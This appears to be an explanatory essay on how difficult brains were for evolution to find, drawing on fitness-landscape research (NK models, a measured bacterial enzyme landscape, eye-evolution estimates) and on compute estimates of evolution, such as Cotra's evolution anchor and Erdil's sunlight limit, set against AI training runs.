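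Nobody knows whether disasters that severe are common on planets like ours, because survivors' records make such disasters look rarer than they are. The repeated evolution of large brains doesn't rule out an early dead end, because octopuses and vertebrates inherited their neurons from the same ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers could get stuck similarly, although they are better able than evolution to abandon a design and try another.

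## What do fitness landscapes show about how hard brains are to find?

We can't tell from the dates of evolutionary events whether the path to intelligence was smooth or whether our ancestors crossed a gap in it by luck. Biologists study such paths using fitness landscapes, which map each possible genotype (an organism's genetic make-up) to its reproductive success, or fitness. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932. In his picture, two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other, and each genotype's height is its fitness. Natural selection tends to carry a population uphill until it reaches a peak, where every neighbouring genotype is less fit. Wright worried that a landscape with many peaks would trap populations on low ones.

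Non-hard Intelligence is partly the claim that the fitness landscape has an uphill path from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours. Nobody has measured that landscape, but biologists have measured small pieces of others, and theorists have worked out how long evolution takes to climb various kinds.

### A smooth landscape and a rugged one

In the 1980s Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model, which generates fitness landscapes with adjustable ruggedness. An organism has $N$ genes, each in state 0 or 1. Its fitness is the sum of $N$ contributions, one per gene, each of which depends on that gene's state and the states of $K$ others. Researchers usually draw the contributions at random, but a small example with chosen numbers is easier to follow.

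A simple example has three genes, each in state 0 or 1. In the smooth version, $K=0$, and each gene contributes 2 to fitness in state 0 and 3 in state 1. In the rugged version, $K=1$, and the genes form a ring. Each gene contributes 2 if it and the next gene are both 0, 3 if both are 1, and nothing if they differ.

| Genes in state 1 | Fitness, smooth ($K=0$) | Fitness, rugged ($K=1$) |
|---|---|---|
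| None | 6 | 6 |
| One | 7 | 2 |
| Two | 8 | 3 |
| All three | 9 | 9 |

Both landscapes have eight genotypes, and 111 is the best in each. On the smooth landscape, a population that starts at 000 can make the three mutations in any order and improve every time. On the rugged landscape it is stuck at 000, because the first mutation cuts its fitness from 6 to 2. A population that starts at a random genotype on the rugged landscape and chooses at random among the uphill steps reaches 111 three times out of four. If it always takes the steepest step, it reaches 111 only half the time, because the steepest step from any genotype with a single 1 leads back to 000.

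Biologists call such interactions between genes epistasis. The more genes each contribution depends on, the more peaks the landscape tends to have. At the extreme, $K=N-1$, every genotype has an independent random fitness. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all $N$ of its neighbours, which happens with probability $1/(N+1)$. With 20 genes, about 50,000 of the million or so genotypes are peaks.

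*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways real populations can leave a low peak. A few harmful mutants may survive long enough to produce a double mutant that is fitter than the peak. In a small population, a harmful mutation can also spread by chance. Simulated populations of intermediate size often reached a higher first peak than very large ones, so a bigger population isn't always better at searching. Sex speeds up the climb by combining useful mutations from different lineages, but once a population is on a peak, sex can keep it there by breaking up the rare combinations that would let it leave.

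### Why the number of possible genomes is a poor measure

As with Moravec's parts that come together in stages, how hard brains are to find depends on whether useful intermediates connect the start to the goal, not just on the number of possible genomes. A thousand genes with two states each have about $10^{301}$ combinations. If only the complete combination had any advantage, blind search would need something like $10^{301}$ tries. But if the landscape is smooth and every gene starts in its worse state, the population needs only a thousand improvements. If mutations hit genes at random and selection keeps only the good ones, it will get there after about 7,500 mutations on average.

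*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) illustrates how long the stages take with an innovation that needs 40 bits of new genetic information and raises fitness by 20%. If it comes in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%, one in 16 random combinations is right for the first stage. Variants with that combination take about 130 generations to grow to half the population, and then the next stage can begin. Even in stages, the process is slow, and the 130 generations don't include the time needed for the variants to arise.

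Evolution can still reach an adaptation when some intermediates are missing, because it needs only one route. In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and his colleagues studied five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 different orders, and resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. Epistasis blocked the other 85% of these direct routes.

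### How long an eye should take

The best-known calculation for a complex organ is Nilsson and Pelger's *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994). They began with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a protective layer and a layer of dark pigment, and described a sequence of shapes that ends in an eye like a fish's. The patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows, and a lens forms inside. Each small change sharpens the image a little.

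They measured the whole transformation in steps of 1% in some length, width or protein density, and it took 1,829 steps. Together these multiply to a change of about 80 million times. They then assumed that natural selection changes a feature by only 0.005% per generation. The number of generations is therefore

$$\frac{1829\times\ln 1.01}{\ln 1.00005}\approx 364{,}000.$$

According to *evolution 16 the evolution of the eye* (2007), a blog post on the model, the slow rate comes from deliberately pessimistic assumptions about heritability, the amount of variation and the strength of selection, and from letting only one part of the eye change in each generation. Even if evolution were a hundred times slower, the eye would take about 36 million generations to evolve, a short time in the history of animals that breed every year.

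*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work was a theoretical model, although people often describe it as a simulation of evolution. Nilsson and Pelger chose the route themselves and calculated how long evolution would take to follow it. Their result is therefore good evidence that a smooth uphill route to an eye exists, which critics of evolution had doubted, but weaker evidence about how often a blind search would take it. The repeated evolution of eyes provides some of the missing evidence.

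*Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* supports Nilsson and Pelger's original estimate but notes that their model covers only the geometry of an isolated eye and leaves out the neural circuitry. For our question, the circuitry is the larger omission. A sharper image helps an animal only if its nervous system can use it. Nilsson and Pelger could rank eye shapes because optics provides a formula for how much detail each one captures, but nobody has a comparable formula for how well a neural circuit supports thought.

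### A landscape measured in bacteria

Part of a protein's fitness landscape is small enough to measure. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited the gene for the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase in the bacterium *E. coli*. The antibiotic trimethoprim blocks this enzyme, and some mutations make the bacteria resistant. The team varied nine letters of DNA, which code for three of the enzyme's amino acids, in all $4^9=262{,}144$ combinations. They grew the bacteria together in trimethoprim and calculated the fitness of 99.7% of the variants from how common each was before and after.

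Some 93% of the variants barely worked. The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as a completely random landscape would have, and 408 of them were less fit than the original enzyme. The team simulated a million populations climbing from random starting points. Despite the many low peaks, which would seem to justify Wright's worry, 76.5% of the populations reached one of the 74 high peaks, after fewer than six mutations on average.

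Populations could reach a typical low peak from only 28 variants, but a typical high peak from more than 90,000. Two high peaks shared about 90% of these starting variants on average, so a population that missed one could usually reach another. Populations that started from the same variant ended up on about 30 different high peaks. Resistance was therefore fairly predictable, as Conway Morris might have expected, while the exact DNA sequence depended on chance, as Gould might have expected.

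The 76.5% success rate excludes nearly half of the variants, mostly ones that didn't work and had no working neighbour. If we count populations starting from the excluded variants as failures, the rate falls to about 39%. That is still high for a landscape with so many poor peaks, but the drop shows how much easier a search is when it starts near something that works.

Other measurements give similar results. *How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, describes another study of the same enzyme. That study found extensive epistasis, but evolution could still reach the highest peak from most starting sequences. Srivastava and colleagues mention a rugged but easily climbed landscape for a different bacterial protein. They caution that researchers have measured too few large landscapes to say what is typical.

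Landscapes with more peaks are also not always harder to search. NK landscapes where each gene interacts with only a few others have relatively few peaks. Yet as the number of genes grows, uphill routes between distant genotypes almost disappear, because certain pairs of genes block them regardless of the other genes' states. Completely random landscapes have far more peaks but often have such routes. It isn't clear which kind of landscape brains have.

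### Mutations that change nothing

Wright's picture also leaves out mutations that have no effect. Many genotypes produce the same phenotype, which is the organism's form and behaviour. For instance, a great many RNA sequences fold into the same shape. Sequences that share a shape and are connected by single mutations form a neutral network. A population can drift across the network without losing fitness, and the further it spreads, the more new shapes come within one mutation of it.

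Suppose a network borders on $\epsilon$ other phenotypes, and every phenotype has a random fitness. The network is a peak only if it is fitter than all of them, which has a chance of

$$P(\text{peak})=\frac{1}{\epsilon+1}.$$

If fitness is assigned at random, a network with nine neighbouring phenotypes is a dead end 10% of the time, and one with 99 neighbours 1% of the time. In 2022 Sam Greenbury and his colleagues tested the idea on three biologically realistic maps from genotype to phenotype. Even with random fitness, they found that populations could usually reach the fittest phenotype through mutations that raised fitness or left it unchanged.

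Large networks can also slow evolution down, because a population may wander in one for a very long time. This happened in a model closer to the growth of a body, Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", which are branching figures that a computer draws from a few genes. Srivastava and colleagues report that 68% of simulated populations ended on a local peak and 32% were still wandering after a million steps. Very few found the target.

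### Why mutation favours simple structures

Mutations are random changes to DNA, but that doesn't make every phenotype equally likely. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this with the old image of monkeys at typewriters. A monkey has practically no chance of typing 500 repetitions of "01" directly. If its keystrokes are a computer program, though, it needs to hit only the 21 characters that tell the computer to print "01" 500 times. Genes work more like the program, because development turns them into a body. In many such systems, the probability $P(p)$ that a random genotype produces a phenotype $p$ has an upper limit:

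$$P(p)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(p)-b}.$$

Here $\tilde K(p)$ is roughly the length of the shortest description of $p$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the system. Every extra unit of complexity cuts the maximum probability by the same factor.

The team tested this on a model of protein assembly in which square tiles stick together into larger shapes. They ran simulated evolution that rewarded shapes of exactly 16 tiles. More than 13 million such shapes are possible, all equally fit, but the 17 most symmetrical made up about 30% of the outcomes. Real protein complexes also tend to be symmetrical. In a database of natural RNA molecules, the team found only 17,603 of the roughly 3 million possible folds for RNA 30 letters long, and these tended to be the simple ones.

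If mutations favour simple structures, brains could be easier to find, because much of a brain repeats and a mutation that adds more of the same cortex needs little new information. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2018), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, found that simulated evolution converged faster with this bias, both in artificial examples and in small biological ones.

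However, a bias towards simplicity helps only if a good design is simple. Common phenotypes can take over a population even when mutation could produce a fitter but rarer one, because the rare one doesn't arise in time. The evidence also comes mostly from molecules. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the bias in biomorphs too, but acknowledges that clear evidence will be harder to get for the development of real animals.

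### Searches that take too long

Some theoretical results are much less encouraging. In computer science, a problem takes polynomial time if the time to solve it grows as a fixed power of its size, and exponential time if each unit added to its size multiplies the time. When search time grows as the square of a gene's length, doubling the length makes the search four times as long, but when it grows exponentially, doubling the length can square the time, and even a planet's worth of organisms soon becomes too few to complete the search.

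Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, asked how long evolution takes to discover a new function. In their simplest model, a DNA sequence works if it is close enough to an ideal sequence, and all other sequences are equally useless, so the population drifts at random until it finds one that works. A random sequence differs from the ideal in about three quarters of its letters, since each letter has a one in four chance of matching. If sequences that different still work, the expected time to find one grows polynomially with sequence length. If a sequence must be any closer to the ideal to work, the expected time grows exponentially.

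This is because drift works against the search. If half the letters are wrong, a random mutation is equally likely to hit a correct letter or a wrong one. Any change to a correct letter spoils it, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong letter puts it right. Mutations therefore lead away from the ideal three times as often as towards it. For a gene of 1,000 letters, about one random sequence in $10^{64}$ has at least half its letters right, while Baum's upper estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived is $10^{40}$.

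Chatterjee and colleagues show that running many independent searches doesn't make evolution fast enough here, and that recombination speeds up the search only by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. Having many randomly scattered targets, each with a slope around it, may not help enough either. Some functions may be so common that a random pool of sequences contains them. Bartel and Szostak isolated a new RNA enzyme from such a pool, but Chatterjee and colleagues doubt that this is a general solution for long sequences.

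Their own solution is a process they call regeneration, in which evolution keeps producing starting points that are a few mutations away from the target. Gene duplication can do this, because the spare copy of a gene can change while the original keeps working. Suppose a copy of 1,000 letters needs two specific changes. The first mutation has a 2 in 3,000 chance of being one of them, and the second has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the other, so about one copy in 4.5 million reaches the target in its first two mutations. Nearly all the others drift away from the target, but a steady supply of new copies makes success likely in polynomial time, even without selection for the intermediate steps.

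This explains how evolution can be good at modifying what already exists but bad at inventing from nothing. It fits the record of animal brains, in which new structures mostly reuse old genes and cell types. It doesn't suggest that the first neuron or the first complex cell was easy to find, unless something only a few changes away already existed.

### Slopes that are too long to climb

Even when an uphill path to a peak exists, evolution may take too long to reach the top. Kaznatcheev challenged the assumption that a population quickly reaches at least the nearest peak in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) and *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). On a smooth landscape with $n$ two-state genes, a population reaches the peak in at most $n$ steps. But he described other landscapes with a single peak and a short path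 to it from everywhere, on which a population that takes uphill steps at random usually needs a time that grows faster than any power of $n$, because there are also countless long uphill paths it can follow. In one such landscape, with 120 genes and one successful mutation per second, the climb would take longer than the time since the Big Bang.

On some NK landscapes with $K=2$, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. If a standard assumption in computer science is right, no evolutionary process can find a peak on every such landscape in polynomial time, even with sex, drift or large jumps.

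These worst-case results prove that hard landscapes exist mathematically. Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from the results, because nobody knows whether organisms face such landscapes. Kaznatcheev also calls this an open empirical question, though he counts complex organisms with costly learning among those that might.

A population that never reaches a peak can also keep improving. Kaznatcheev sees this as a way for evolution to stay open-ended without any change in the environment. Human-level intelligence needn't be a peak, so how hard it is to find depends on how soon a path passes through it. A long climb may do so early, late or never.

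### What natural selection can learn

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a form of learning. In his model, an ideal behaviour specifies the best response to every situation, and an organism's fitness is how often its response matches the ideal. He calls a class of behaviours evolvable if some scheme of mutation and selection gets close to any ideal in the class, from any starting point and with high probability. The number of generations, the population size and the number of trials per organism must all grow no faster than polynomially with the size of the problem.

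Some simple rules fail this test. Suppose there are 100 cues, each present half the time, and the best response depends on whether the number present among a particular 50 is odd or even. An organism that tracks 49 of those 50 responds correctly half the time, the same as one that guesses or tracks entirely the wrong cues. Selection therefore can't favour organisms that are closer to the right set, and there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets.

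As Kaznatcheev explains, evolution in Valiant's model is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning from statistics. Natural selection depends only on an organism's overall score, not on a record of its individual successes and mistakes. A learner that remembers individual cases has more information. In the example with the cues, a program could use ordinary algebra to work out the rule from little more than a hundred recorded cases. Evolution may therefore be able to find an organism that learns a behaviour even when it cannot find the behaviour directly.

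Valiant's definition requires success for every ideal in a class from every starting point, whereas evolution on Earth had to succeed only once, from one starting point. The definition is most useful for ruling out broad claims that selection can find anything. According to Kaznatcheev, no biologists were working with it in 2013.

### How much a genome can specify

Much of what an adult brain contains comes from growth and experience, so evolution didn't have to find it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. By Lancaster's figures, the human cortex has some 14 trillion more synapses than that of other great apes. Specifying each synapse's target among roughly 16 billion cortical neurons would take about 34 bits, so a wiring list for the extra synapses alone would fill about 80,000 genomes. Real connections are mostly local, so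 a more efficient list would be shorter, but even one bit per synapse would exceed the genome's capacity more than 2,000 times over.

Researchers call this limit the genomic bottleneck. Genes overcome it by encoding rules. They determine which proteins a cell makes, and those proteins affect when the cell divides, where its fibres grow and which cells it connects to. Other genes help set how a synapse strengthens or weakens with use, so experience can adjust the connections. A rule such as "connect to nearby cells of type B and keep the connections that are often active together" takes up the same space in the genome whether it applies to a thousand neurons or a billion.

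Hannun (2021) argues in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* that this indirect encoding is essential, because a direct list scales poorly as organisms become more complex. He cites early work on evolving artificial neural networks in which indirect encodings solved harder problems than direct ones, and much faster.

The 6 billion bits are an upper limit on what the genes specify, and the true figure for the brain is surely lower, since much of the genome has other uses or no known use. Genome size is also a poor measure of complexity, because some simple organisms have far more DNA than we do.

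Short recipes can be extremely hard to guess, so the bottleneck does not show that intelligence is easy to find, even though its recipe fits on a compact disc. If each of Baum's $10^{40}$ creatures had been one random try at a specific string of DNA, with no reward for partial success, evolution could be expected to find a string of about 66 letters. Finding anything much longer would have required useful intermediates, a similar string to start from, or luck.

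By the same arithmetic, one small gap could make intelligence as rare as it is under Hard Intelligence, where the chance per creature is about 1 in $10^{1040}$. That is the chance of randomly hitting one exact string of about 1,730 DNA letters, which is shorter than an average human gene. Real genes tolerate many changes, so few functions need an exact string that long. Still, one gap of this size would be enough, even if the rest of the path were smooth.

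Evolution can also make its search easier by changing what it searches through. In a pattern known from computer search, problems get harder as they grow until the system shifts to a different type of solution, after which they get easier. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* examines whether the origin of complex cells followed this pattern. Rules for growth might have made nervous systems easier to find in a similar way, but this is a guess.

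### From proteins and eyes to brains

The landscape that Papkou and colleagues measured covers nine letters of DNA in one environment, where fitness depended mainly on resistance to one drug. A brain depends on thousands of genes. More genes give a population more directions in which to escape a low peak, but also more interactions that can block its escape. Srivastava and colleagues report that, in one family of model landscapes, adding possible states for each gene created more uphill paths to the highest peak but made populations less likely to reach it. We therefore can't simply extrapolate from the enzyme to brains.

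The fitness of a brain also depends on the animal's food, its predators, its parents and the rest of its body. In the earlier example of a mammal that gains a billion neurons, the mutation raised fitness in a changeable environment and lowered it in a stable one. Most landscape theory assumes that fitness values stay fixed. A changing landscape might free a population from a low peak, or remove a slope it was halfway up.

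The evidence about the fitness landscape of brains is indirect. Kotrschal's guppies show that selection could produce small increases in brain size within two generations. The primate trend suggests that a longer slope leads from a monkey's brain to one of human size, and repeated evolution suggests that several routes lead to complex cognition. All of this evidence concerns animals that already had working brains, and both the theory of regeneration and the enzyme results suggest that the search is easier from such a starting point. No one has measured the landscape that led to the first neurons, and we have no second case to study unless neurons evolved separately in comb jellies. The mathematics allows that stretch to have been anything from a gentle slope to a gap of a few hundred letters.

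## How much searching did evolution do?

The chance that evolution finds a brain depends on the size of its search as well as the shape of the landscape. Baum measured that size by counting creatures, but AI forecasters usually count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The two best-known estimates are hard to compare because one is a total in FLOP and the other is a rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

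### Cotra's evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six estimates, the evolution anchor, is based on all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Sempere quotes her derivation in full in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*.

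Cotra took neurons to be about 600 million years old, which she rounded to $10^{16}$ seconds. For the amount of computation at any one moment, she used nematodes, tiny worms of which $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ are alive at a time. She assumed $10^{21}$ animals that each perform 10,000 FLOP/s:

$$10^{21}\times10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s}=10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s},$$

$$10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times10^{16}\ \text{s}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

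Seven billion people at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s each would add nearly as much, but for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none. Cotra therefore treated a nematode-sized animal as the average ancestor.

Rounding the dates changes the total by a factor of two or three. Cotra's figure of 10,000 FLOP/s per worm adds much more uncertainty. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons, so the figure comes to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, far less than many models of a neuron need.

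### Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons. They left out the roughly $5\times10^{30}$ bacteria and similar cells alive today, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. (Baum thought some progress relevant to AI came earlier, in the way the genome is organised.) They assumed that each of the $10^{19}$ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000. This is deliberately high, because most small insects have only a few thousand. That gives $10^{24}$ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Before farming, humans had fewer than $10^{18}$ neurons in total.

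They then imagined a computer that runs through a billion years of evolution in one year. If each neuron costs $c$ FLOP/s to simulate, the computer needs a speed of

$$10^{25}\times10^{9}\times c=10^{34}c\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

A year has about $3\times10^7$ seconds, so the total is about $3\times10^{41}c$ FLOP, however long the run takes.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron ($c$) | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
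|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ | $3\times10^{41}$ to $3\times10^{42}$ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | $10^{37}$ | $3\times10^{44}$ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | $10^{40}$ | $4\times10^{47}$ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ | $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ | $4\times10^{50}$ to $4\times10^{51}$ |

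Shulman and Bostrom give a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s. The top agrees with the table, but the bottom appears to be a thousand times too low, since it would allow each neuron only a thousandth of an operation per second. Correcting it strengthens their argument that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. At the pace they cite, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, the fastest supercomputers would go from $10^{16}$ FLOP/s at the time of the paper to nearly $10^{31}$ a century later. That is almost the minimum they printed, but about a thousand times below the corrected one.

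The corrected minimum of $3\times10^{41}$ FLOP is close to Cotra's $10^{41}$ partly by luck. Shulman and Bostrom count about 30 times as many neurons as Cotra's worms would have, but their least demanding model uses about a thirtieth as much computation for each. The most demanding model in the table uses ten orders of magnitude more computation than the least demanding, and nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters for intelligence.

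### What would the environment cost?

Neurons respond to an animal's surroundings, so a computer that reruns evolution has to simulate those too. Sempere compares this with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which needed the state of the board as well as its own network. He doesn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, and the possible costs vary enormously:

| What the computer simulates, besides neurons | Extra computation over evolutionary time (FLOP) |
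|---|---|
| One game world like that of Minecraft | $5\times10^{27}$ |
| The Earth's atmosphere, as in an existing global model | $4\times10^{29}$ |
| Near-photorealistic surroundings for 10 billion human-sized creatures | $5\times10^{40}$ |
| A graphics card's worth of surroundings for every nematode | $10^{48}$ |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | $10^{60}$ |

The top two figures come from Ahuja and Schmidt's draft review of the criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Either would be too small to change the rounded figure of $10^{41}$. The graphics-card figures follow from a reader's comment on Sempere's post. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered much and preferred the human-sized version, which would raise Cotra's total by only about half.

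The last row is from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which makes a more basic objection. When a child learns, computation in its brain improves the brain. Evolution improves DNA, and a worm's neurons contribute to that only by helping the worm reproduce, as its gut also does. By this argument, there is no reason to count only the neurons. The essay assumes $10^{28}$ atoms per person, $10^{10}$ people and a factor of $10^6$ for everything else, with one FLOP/s per atom. Over $10^{16}$ seconds this comes to $10^{60}$ FLOP, although the essay gives $10^{70}$ because of an error in multiplying the atoms. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP/s per atom is much too low, because every atom affects the others around it.

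The essay is right that selection acts on whole organisms, but it doesn't follow that an engineer has to simulate them atom by atom. Shulman and Bostrom expect a purpose-built test of reasoning to work better than a copy of nature, and they think it could judge a design in far fewer operations than a lifetime of neural activity. (Robots in the real world would get their physics free, but they would live at normal speed, and important developments might take millions of years.)

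Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but gave up. They noticed that any answer would defeat the purpose of the anchor, which is meant to be based on what evolution actually used rather than on a guess about what would have been enough.

### A limit from sunlight

In an argument that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, Ege Erdil started from energy instead of counting animals. The Earth gets about $4\times10^{24}$ joules from sunlight each year. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which rises with temperature and is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at the temperature of the Earth's surface. A year of sunlight could therefore power about $10^{45}$ erasures, and a billion years of sunlight about $10^{54}$.

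Erdil then reduced the figure for three reasons:

- Each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy.
- Only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the energy went into evolution.

Together these remove 8 to 11 orders of magnitude, which leaves between $10^{43}$ and $10^{46}$ FLOP. Erdil chose $10^{45}$. Only the $10^{54}$ figure is based on physics and the rest is estimation, but the result is useful because it doesn't depend on the number of nematodes or the compute needed to simulate a neuron.

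Erdil's limit is on how much computation life could have done, which is different from how much a computer would need to simulate life. Simulating a process can take far more energy than the process itself, so an estimate of $10^{60}$ FLOP for simulating every atom doesn't contradict the limit.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the limit by assuming that the Earth turned sunlight into computation no more efficiently than a human does. They got $2\times10^{40}$ FLOP using the energy needs of the whole body and $6\times10^{40}$ using only the brain's. These totals are hard to reproduce from the description. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets $5\times10^{13}$ FLOP from each joule, so a billion years of sunlight would yield about $2\times10^{47}$ FLOP at the same efficiency. Their lower figures must depend on further large reductions, so they are a weak reason to lower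 Cotra's estimate.

### A correction for luck

Sempere accepts that a literal rerun of evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as humans. That holds only if the Earth was not unusually lucky. If evolution doesn't produce such intelligence on most planets, the computation done on one planet is not enough to make success likely.

Erdil estimated the correction with a model by Robin Hanson in which one planet in $10^{20}$ produces a civilisation that expands through space, after about six hard steps. Multiplying the search by $10^{20}$ would overstate the cost, because it helps more to run one planet for longer than to run many planets side by side. As the dating argument showed, the chance of completing $n$ hard steps grows as $t^n$. With six equally hard steps, a planet would need roughly

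$$10^{20/6}\approx2{,}000$$

times as long to have a good chance of success. With three steps it would need about 5 million times as long. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably within six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's total to at most $10^{47}$ FLOP.

This correction is small only because the steps are equally hard. If a single step accounts for all the improbability, extra time has no such advantage and the full factor of $10^{20}$ applies. Under Hard Intelligence, where one living planet in $10^{1000}$ succeeds, even six equally hard steps would need about $10^{167}$ times as long.

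Erdil also suggested that no correction may be needed. If everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, and hard steps come about 300 million years apart, that period probably contains no hard steps. But 300 million years is an average, so human intelligence could itself be a recent hard step. The suggestion also assumes that engineers can start from something as good as an ape's brain.

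### Which brains would the computer search?

To repeat evolution's search, a programmer has to specify the kinds of brain the program may try. Jennifer Lin argues in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* that we don't know how to specify a set of designs that contains a general intelligence and is small enough to search. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she points out that brains have more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, with signals running forwards and backwards, and that brains change their structure during life. The program would also need simulated bodies with senses and limbs, so that better brains led to better survival.

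Hannun describes the trade-off this creates. Every assumption a designer builds in reduces the computation needed by shrinking the set of possibilities to search, but it might also exclude the designs that work. With fewer assumptions, the search needs more computation and its results become harder to recognise as intelligent.

Lin didn't quantify the objection, and it may not be possible to. If the program's options leave out every workable design, the search will fail whether it uses $10^{41}$ FLOP or $10^{60}$. How seriously someone takes this depends largely on what they already believe about brains. In the comments on Lin's review, one reader put the chance of such a missing ingredient at 5% at most, and thought Cotra would say 10% and Lin 50%. Lin agreed that the dispute came down to differing intuitions.

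### How much could engineers save?

The objections so far mostly raise the estimate, but there are also good reasons to lower it. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Populations grew to whatever size the food supply allowed, which may be much larger than an efficient search needs. An engineer could change all of this and set tests that get steadily harder. In the earlier example of a mutation that helped in only one in ten thousand births, rewarding it in every birth would cut the search by another four orders of magnitude.

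Shulman and Bostrom say that the total saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. Starting from $3\times10^{41}$ FLOP, a saving of 5 orders leaves $3\times10^{36}$, which is still far out of reach. A saving of 25 orders leaves $3\times10^{16}$, which the fastest supercomputer of 2012 could do in about three seconds. A saving that large is believable only if we start from one of the neuron models that take a lot of computation.

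According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two or three years until it was about 5 orders of magnitude below its 2020 level, at $10^{36}$ FLOP. Marius Hobbhahn thinks evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the evolution anchor should get 3% of the weight in the overall forecast, rather than the 10% Cotra gave it.

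### Is computation the right thing to count?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the whole method. As Ahuja and Schmidt report, he argues that AI advances through new ideas that change how programs work, and that no amount of computing power would have made the 1960s chatbot ELIZA as capable as GPT-3. If the decisive ideas are still to come, the computing power that 2020 algorithms need is a poor guide to how much the programs that finally succeed will need. Scott Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian scientist who predicts spaceships from the trend in the size of ships.

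Carl Shulman answers that researchers tend to find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power soon after they get it. If so, new ideas still matter, but hardware determines when they arrive, and counting FLOP remains sensible. Even people who agree that new ideas are essential disagree about how soon they will lead to powerful AI. Yudkowsky expects this to happen much sooner than Cotra's method implies, while Lin can imagine the ideas taking well over 30 years.

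Yudkowsky's objection is a reason not to use the anchor as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that some very large amount of computation would be enough, because a better idea would only lower the requirement. The narrower claim is still open to doubt because FLOP may be a poor unit for what brains do. Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates for the human brain alone range from $10^{12}$ to $7\times10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

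### How training runs compare

The largest known training run used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. It produced Grok 4, a language model from xAI. At Cotra's rate of $10^{25}$ FLOP/s, the world's nervous systems do that much computation in 50 seconds. Her total is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4.

| | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
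|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training | $5\times10^{26}$ | 1 |
| Cotra's median based on what one brain computes while growing up | $10^{27}$ | 2 |
| Evolution anchor after Cotra's maximum algorithmic savings | $10^{36}$ | 2 billion |
| Evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ | 200 trillion |
| Erdil's limit from sunlight | $10^{45}$ | 2 million trillion |

Larger runs may exist, because developers often don't publish these figures. Epoch AI marks its estimate for Claude Opus 4, about $1.5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, as speculative. But a tenfold error would hardly affect a gap of 14 orders of magnitude.

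Training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that somehow continued, they would reach the evolution anchor of $10^{41}$ FLOP about 20 years after Grok 4, in the mid-2040s. But planned hardware is far too small for that. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs every month by the end of 2027. At an estimated $2.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP per run, that site would take almost two trillion years to reach $10^{41}$ FLOP.

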